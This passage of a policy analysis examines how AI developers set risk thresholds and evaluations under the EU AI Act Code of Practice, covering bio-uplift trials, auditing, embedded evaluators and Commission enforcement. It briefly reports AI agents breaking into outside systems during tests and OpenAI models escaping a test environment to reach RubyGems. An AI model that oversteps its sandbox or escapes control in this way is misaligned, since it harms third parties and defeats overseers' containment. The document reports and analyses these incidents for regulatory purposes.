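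These findings deserve some caution because the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The advantage in growing cells was statistically significant only among regular attenders (P = 0.025), and excluding dropouts can distort a comparison between randomised groups. Hong and colleagues also tested several outcomes without adjusting for the greater chance that one would look significant by luck. A modest benefit is still the most plausible reading, because so many of the steps point the same way.

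The trial is a better proxy for real laboratory work than any question set, but its participants had both advantages and disadvantages compared with a real attacker. They didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. An attacker, however, could take longer than eight weeks and might already have some training in biology. The Code requires elicitation to match the relevant misusers, so a trial with novices can't determine the risk in a scenario that involves a trained biologist.

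### The same models on computer-based tests

Many of the same models had looked far more useful on written tests. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3 throughout.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems on a computer, with or without AI. The models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

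| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate across all eight benchmarks (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose roughly 3.4 times, from about 5% to just over 17%.

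The study was small, with 57 participants, and only ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions. A few participants found questions from two of the benchmarks online, so the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those benchmarks. But the effect was large, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison.

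The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, for example, they scored 49.2% by themselves, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. So the company could get two very different indicators from the same model and the same questions. The lower score shows what these novices achieved in 2025, but the higher one is a better guide to what they might achieve once they learn to use the model well.

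The laboratory results may have been poor because written advice can't replace practical skill. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the trial's records in November 2026 and found another cause, which they report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

Participants could do one planning step in the DNA task entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were right. According to the laboratory notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the practical part was up to 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

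The recount covers only people who had AI, so it doesn't change the comparison between the groups. It does suggest that bad advice from the models, as well as a lack of practical skill, held many participants back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to newer models.

A company might have a tier for models that "significantly" help novices, defined as doubling their success rate. The laboratory trial's main estimate of 0.79 is well below that threshold, but the upper end of its range, 2.62, is above it, so the result would depend on which figure the company used. Anthropic's planning exercise with Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, had found a benefit of about 2.5 times. The trial can't rule out a laboratory effect of that size, so it would not have justified removing the model's stronger safeguards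 if the decision were based on the upper end.

Laboratory success is only a proxy for harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold benefit in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### When to check a result again

The Code requires a company to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples include better evaluation methods and developments that undermine an evaluation's external validity. A company can skip the six-monthly update for its most capable models if their capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, the tools and access they have) are unchanged. An old result for an unchanged model can therefore remain in place until the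 company notices a reason to doubt it, even if users have meanwhile become much better at getting help from the model.

A date on the indicator would make the company look. Write *T* for the threshold, *U* for the upper end of the interval and *g* for the number of points that users are likely to add each month. The result stays below the threshold for about

(*T* − *U*) / *g* months.

In the hospital example, outside users typically added eight points in six months, or about 1.3 a month. If the upper end is 42%, eight points below the 50% threshold, the company has six months before it must check again. The result of 180 out of 400 has an upper end of 49.9%, which leaves only a couple of days after release. The safety margin should cover this growth, so the company can choose a sensible margin only after deciding how long the result has to last.

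The company would therefore report something like this: "The model solved 180 of 400 hacking tasks in March (95% interval 40% to 49.9%), with standard tools, ten hours and one attempt per task. We will repeat the test before release and whenever users gain access to better tools." Readers need the conditions to compare the result with a later one, and the interval to see that 45% is not comfortably below the threshold.

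It would be impractical to repeat an eight-week laboratory trial that often. A company could instead check regularly whether new models still make the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found, and run another trial once the models stop making them. New models have already stopped making several of these mistakes, so a company that still relies on the 2025 trial to show that its current model gives novices little help needs new evidence.

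## How unclear definitions affect compliance and auditing

Two companies can test their models equally well and still draw opposite conclusions, because the Code leaves each of them to decide how much risk is acceptable. The case that this is a serious defect has four steps:

1. Providers write their own risk tiers and their own rules for accepting risk.
2. The Code's main conditions, that tiers be "measurable" and "appropriate" and risks "acceptable", don't fix a test or a level.
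3. Two providers can therefore read the same result differently and both follow the Code.
4. An auditor can then check whether a provider kept to its framework, but has no common standard for whether the framework is strict enough.

Nobody disputes that providers write their own tiers. The rest is easier to judge with an example.

### Two companies with the same score

Alder and Birch are hypothetical companies that have signed the Code. Each tests one model on the same 50 practice servers under the same conditions, and each model breaks into 30. Both have a tier for models that can break into ordinary company networks, but they define it differently.

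| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 60% | 60% |
| Safety margin | 8 points | 5 points |
| Score plus margin | 68% | 65% |
| Threshold for the tier | 50% | 80% |
| Has the model reached the tier? | Yes | No |
| Harmful requests that the filters must stop | 99 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Risk as described to the AI Office | "Moderate" | "Moderate" |

If criminals send each company 10,000 requests for help with hacking, and the filters perform exactly as required, about 100 get through at Alder and about 1,000 at Birch.

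Both frameworks have the features that are easy to check. Their tiers describe a capability and include numbers, each company keeps a safety margin, and each framework has a higher tier that the company's model hasn't reached. An auditor who compared the companies' decisions with their frameworks would pass both companies.

Birch may have a good reason for its higher threshold, such as selling the model only to a few hundred firms whose identity it has checked, whereas Alder runs a free chatbot. But Birch's managers may instead have chosen 80% because they expected the model to score about 60%. The framework and the test result would look the same in either case.

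Alder's stricter rules also expose it to more legal risk. If its filters stop only 97 of 100 requests, it has broken its own rules, even though it lets through less than a third of what Birch's rules allow. A company whose tier covered models that "substantially" help attackers would be harder to catch breaking its rules than either Alder or Birch. The requirement that tiers be measurable is meant to prevent such wording, but it can't until somebody decides what "measurable" means. Until then, a cautious lawyer might well advise a company to put fewer numbers in its framework.

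### How much the wording rules out

The glossary by Samwald and colleagues defines the Code's term "appropriate" as, roughly, suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether a company follows best practice, the state of the art or something better. Birch therefore has to explain why its 80% threshold is suitable, and can't just say that the Code lets it choose. It needs a good explanation if most other companies act at about 50%.

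The rule that companies must read the Code in light of its purpose also excludes extreme choices. Birch couldn't set the threshold at 100%, because a model that broke into 49 of the 50 servers would stay below it. It also couldn't define the tier by a test unrelated to hacking.

These rules don't settle whether a threshold of 50% or 80% is right. Best practice offers limited guidance because only a handful of companies have experience to draw on, and Stelling and colleagues found few numerical thresholds in the frameworks they graded. The glossary also doesn't define "acceptable", although the release decision depends on that word. Two companies can therefore read the same result differently within a range of defensible thresholds, and the width of that range will remain unknown until the AI Office rejects a threshold.

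### Judging a company under Article 55

The AI Office doesn't have to accept a company's framework, because the company's duties come from Article 55. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office can evaluate the model itself if Birch's documents don't provide the information it needs. The Office can also do so after a formal alert from the scientific panel. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level, Article 93 lets the Commission require Birch to reduce the risk, regardless of Birch's framework.

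For the AI Office, this is a good answer to the last step of the argument, because the Office has the authority to find a framework too lenient. But Article 55 doesn't set a level of risk for it to apply. The Office would have to explain why 80% was too high, and Birch could reply that it had followed a Code the Commission itself had confirmed as adequate. The EU's Court of Justice can review any fine, so the Office would have to persuade judges as well.

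The Office could win such a case by showing, for instance, that people with ordinary computer skills broke into a realistic company network with the help of Birch's model. It would then have to show something similar about the next company's model. A private auditor is in a weaker position because it has no power to order an evaluation or to decide what Article 55 requires.

Defenders of the Code can also point out that open-ended words are common in EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, requires "appropriate" security for personal data without specifying a type of encryption. Companies manage to comply partly because regulators have decided so many cases since 2018 that a lawyer can often find one that resembles the client's. Article 55 will produce far fewer cases because it covers so few providers. It is also easier to compare how two companies store passwords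 than how much risk of a biological attack they consider acceptable.

Financial auditing is a closer analogy for the problem facing AI auditors. Company accounts involve a lot of judgment, but auditors can assess them because the accounts follow shared rules. If each company wrote its own definition of profit, an auditor could confirm that it had applied the definition consistently, but investors would learn little from that.

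Writing fixed numbers into the law would create other problems. Companies could game them, as the drafters feared when they dropped their numerical targets, and the numbers would soon go out of date. For example, a legal threshold of 60% on Cybench would no longer separate any of the leading models. These problems are strong reasons not to put a fixed score in the Code, but weaker reasons to reject a common test that the AI Office can replace, or a requirement that companies explain the thresholds they choose.

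### What companies gain and lose

Flexibility helps companies. Developers that already had frameworks could adapt them instead of starting again, and a company can choose tests that suit its product. A uniform set of tests might oblige a small firm to pay for a laboratory trial with little relevance to its model's capabilities.

In exchange, companies have less legal certainty. The maximum fine is €15 million for a company with worldwide turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for one with turnover of €20 billion. Birch won't find out whether its threshold was acceptable until the AI Office objects, perhaps months after other firms have built products on the model.

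Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct, and it must take the provider's commitments under the Code into account. A provider that made an honest mistake about an unclear term would therefore have a defence against a fine. It would have less protection against an order to restrict or withdraw the model, which could cost it more.

Each company also has to pay for setting and defending its own thresholds. The expense is minor for a large developer, but a firm with three safety staff might copy a competitor's framework instead. This would make frameworks more similar but no better justified.

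Careful companies lose most when risk descriptions can't be compared. Suppose Alder spends two extra months improving its filters while Birch's model is already on sale, and both then describe the risk as "moderate". A customer who reads only that word has no reason to prefer Alder.

### The Model Report as an audit record

The Digital Services Act requires an annual outside audit of the largest online platforms, but the AI Act doesn't require one for general-purpose models. Under the Code, companies review their own frameworks, normally every 12 months. They have to consider whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. An outsider checking their conclusions would start with the Model Report.

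| What the Model Report contains | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| All evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks | Whether the company ignored an unfavourable result |
| How the company ran and scored each test, and how it brought out the model's abilities | Whether another team could repeat the test |
| At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Whether the model did what its score suggests |
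| Reasons for going ahead, including the safety margin | Whether the decision follows from the company's own criteria |
| Conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold | Whether the company should have repeated its assessment |
| Reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none | Whether anyone independent reached a different result |

This is much more material than companies have to publish, and it would let an auditor find many of the errors that make a test result misleading.

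Five samples won't always reveal scoring errors, though. In an earlier example, faulty scoring software missed 8 of a model's 26 break-ins on a test of 40 servers. Five random samples would include at least one of those eight attempts about 69% of the time. If the software had scored only two attempts wrongly, the chance would be about 24%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which would be sensible whenever a score is close to a threshold.

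An auditor also depends on the company's view of which results are relevant. If Birch ran a second hacking test, got a worse result and left it out, the report might not show that the test took place, though someone inside the company would probably know. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool that people working with providers can use to report possible violations to the AI Office.

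Suppose Birch's report is complete and the scoring is correct. Birch gives the score of 60%, adds the margin of five points, and concludes that it can release the model because 65% is below 80%. The auditor can confirm every step except the choice of 80%. The Code requires companies to justify their acceptance criteria, but it doesn't prescribe a form. Birch might justify the 80% by writing that "in our experts' judgment, models below this level do not give criminals significant help", which the auditor would have no way to test.

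### Outside evaluators and embedded assessors

Companies that follow the Code have to let qualified, independent outside experts evaluate their models for systemic risks. They are exempt if the model counts as similarly safe to one they have already assessed, or if they can't find suitable evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds nobody has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how much to allow.

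In 2026 two companies went beyond ordinary outside testing. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six staff members of the evaluation organisation METR had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

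In mid-November, OpenAI announced a similar scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

People inside a company could find out what Birch's Model Report leaves open, such as when managers chose the threshold, whether they changed it after the first results came in, and whether the safety team objected. For that purpose, a short delay before publication does little damage, unless the company releases the model in the meantime. Redactions could do more, because a company that treated the reasons for its threshold as confidential would remove the part of the report that readers most needed.

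METR's staff are only partly comparable to bank examiners. Bank examiners work for a supervisor that can impose penalties, and they apply capital rules that the bank didn't write. METR's staff can report that they find a threshold too lenient, but Anthropic has no legal duty to agree.

The arrangements might also make it harder for the Commission to find its own experts. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets rules for independent experts who evaluate models on the Commission's behalf. To judge their independence, the Commission must consider whether they had a contract with the provider concerned, or any other provider, in at least the previous twelve months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and several of the best known now have agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic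 or both.

### Powers and requests since August 2026

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't sufficient. These dialogues can clarify an unclear term for the company involved, but other companies and outside auditors can't see how the Office interpreted it.

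Dialogue with providers had mixed results in the year before the powers took effect. An official said in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

If talks fail, the Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, under the implementing act that entered into force on 10 August. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have, and the provider may have to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Evaluators could then test Birch's model without its filters and train it further on hacking tasks, so they wouldn't have to rely on Birch's figure of 60%.

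In urgent cases involving a risk of serious harm, if the Commission has provisionally found an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Providers get at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, or five years from when the conduct ended if it was continuous or repeated.

Refusing to answer a request for information is punishable in itself (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and so is giving incomplete or misleading information, according to Lawfare. These duties are much easier to enforce than the duty to have "appropriate" tiers, because the AI Office can show that a company failed to answer without first settling how much risk is acceptable.

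The Commission sent its first information requests on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to a Commission spokesman quoted in Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). It asked developers of the most advanced models about security and safety, and the wider group about copyright and training data. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the security and safety questions covered how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

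None of the published descriptions mentions risk tiers or thresholds. The Commission may have asked about them privately, and the question about evaluators' recommendations could lead to a discussion of them. But it makes sense for a new regulator to start with questions that companies can answer with records.

OpenAI and Anthropic received particular attention because their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The AI Office asked for more details in November. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and could open formal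 proceedings before the end of the month. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model so far, or to have published a decision or guidance on what makes a tier measurable.

### Whether the law covers tests before release

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed a different problem of definition, which could matter more in the first cases. The AI Act applies to models that a company places "on the market" and generally exempts research, testing and development before that point. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption prevents the AI Office from acting on accidents during testing.

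The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on advanced models apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is a product law built around the moment a product reaches the market.

The Code partly supports the Commission's view, because companies that sign it agree to assess risks during development. But signing is voluntary, and the Code can't extend the powers that the Act gives the Commission. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could examine the version of a model that a company sells but might have no power over an unreleased version that escaped from a test, even though the unreleased version may pose a greater risk of loss of control.

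Some duties are easier to apply, such as incident reporting, because it is easy to check whether the AI Office received a report. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

### Pace and resources

Critics think the Commission is moving too slowly. Axel Voss, a German MEP from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November, several organisations and researchers sent European leaders an open letter calling on the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and the removal of models where necessary (summarised in Uuk, 2026). The signatories also object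 that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, such as those about evaluation results.

That would require staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 5 to 15 providers have models with systemic risk, that is about two to seven people per provider. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the number to 160 by 2030.

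The unit has help from a 60-member scientific panel, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents in October. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the AI Office on testing, and outside contractors are developing tests and risk models. Still, vague definitions are a particular problem for a small regulator. When every company has its own tiers, tests and thresholds, staff have to work out each framework from scratch before they can question it. A common format would save them time even if the thresholds remained different.

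### Standards and guidance

A harmonised standard would give companies the most legal protection, but developing one is likely to be slow. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures in the autumn of 2025 to speed up their work on the AI Act. Most of that work concerns high-risk systems such as hiring software. As of early December 2026, no harmonised standard for Article 55 appears to be available.

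A standard wouldn't necessarily make the definitions clearer either. Many management standards require an organisation to set criteria, document them and review them regularly, without specifying what they should be. A standard like that for AI risk would repeat the Code's requirements and give Birch a presumption of conformity for its 80% threshold. Companies would gain certainty, but the AI Office would find it harder to challenge a lenient framework.

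The AI Office could publish guidance much sooner, stating, for example, that a tier is measurable only if the company gives it a fully defined indicator, including the quantity, the test and the action that follows. The guidance would take a page or two and wouldn't require anyone to use a particular number. It wouldn't bind the courts, but they generally expect the Commission to follow its own guidelines or explain any departure, so companies could rely on it to some extent.

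The main risk of such guidance is false precision, so for loss of control or biological weapons, the guidance would have to allow tiers that expert panels assess, provided the company says in advance who sits on the panel and what evidence would count.

### A shared set of indicators

Companies could also report results on a few common tests while keeping their own thresholds. Alder and Birch used the same servers, but real companies would probably use different ones, and the AI Office might not notice that their models were equally capable. With a common test, the difference between the 50% and 80% thresholds would be obvious, and the Office could ask both companies to explain it.

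The "comparable scale" for tiers in the second draft of the Code of Practice had a similar aim to common indicators, but it would have been more demanding, since companies would have had to align their tiers with one another's. The AI Office has already commissioned private tests, which companies can't train their models on, and it could replace these tests once most models score near the maximum.

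Hacking is the best place to begin, because software can usually determine whether a model broke into a server. The other risks are harder to assess, because question sets and questionnaires are weak evidence of them. If the AI Office chose a poor indicator, companies might focus on it and neglect better tests of their own. The AI Office should therefore use the common results to compare frameworks, and let companies argue from other evidence when they set their tiers.

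### A written chain from result to tier

A more modest remedy would be to require each company to write down every step between its test result and its decision. Birch's version might look like this:

- **Result:** the model broke into 30 of 50 practice servers (95% interval 46% to 72%), with standard tools and ten hours per server.
- **Meaning:** below a score of 80%, criminals without special training still need an expert to get past a company's security staff.
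- **Risk:** few criminal groups have such an expert, so the model adds less than €20 million a year in expected damage.
- **Limit:** Birch accepts up to €40 million a year in added damage.
- **Decision:** the model stays in the lower tier, and filters that stop 90 of 100 harmful requests are enough.

An auditor can do much more with this reasoning than with "in our experts' judgment". The practice servers had no security staff, so the test result doesn't support the claim that an expert is needed. The auditor could suggest a trial in which ten people without special training use the model against a guarded practice network. If four of them got in, Birch's reason for choosing 80% would be wrong, and Birch would have to lower the threshold or find a better reason. The auditor could also ask where the €20 million figure came from.

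Writing this down would take little work compared with running the tests, and a company that has thought about its threshold should already know most of it. The chain also allows for legitimate differences. If Birch sells only to customers it has checked, it can say so in the step on risk and estimate how much that changes the risk.

Companies could still write plausible chains around thresholds they had chosen for other reasons. Experts would also disagree about the estimates, as the two panels did over Cybench. And an auditor who found no error in Birch's reasoning might still think €40 million of damage a year was far too much. But the disagreement would then be about a stated amount, which the AI Office could accept or reject in a decision that other companies could learn from.

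The AI Office can already use a request for information to ask a company for the reasoning behind a threshold, without a new Code or standard. A company that refused to answer would risk a fine.
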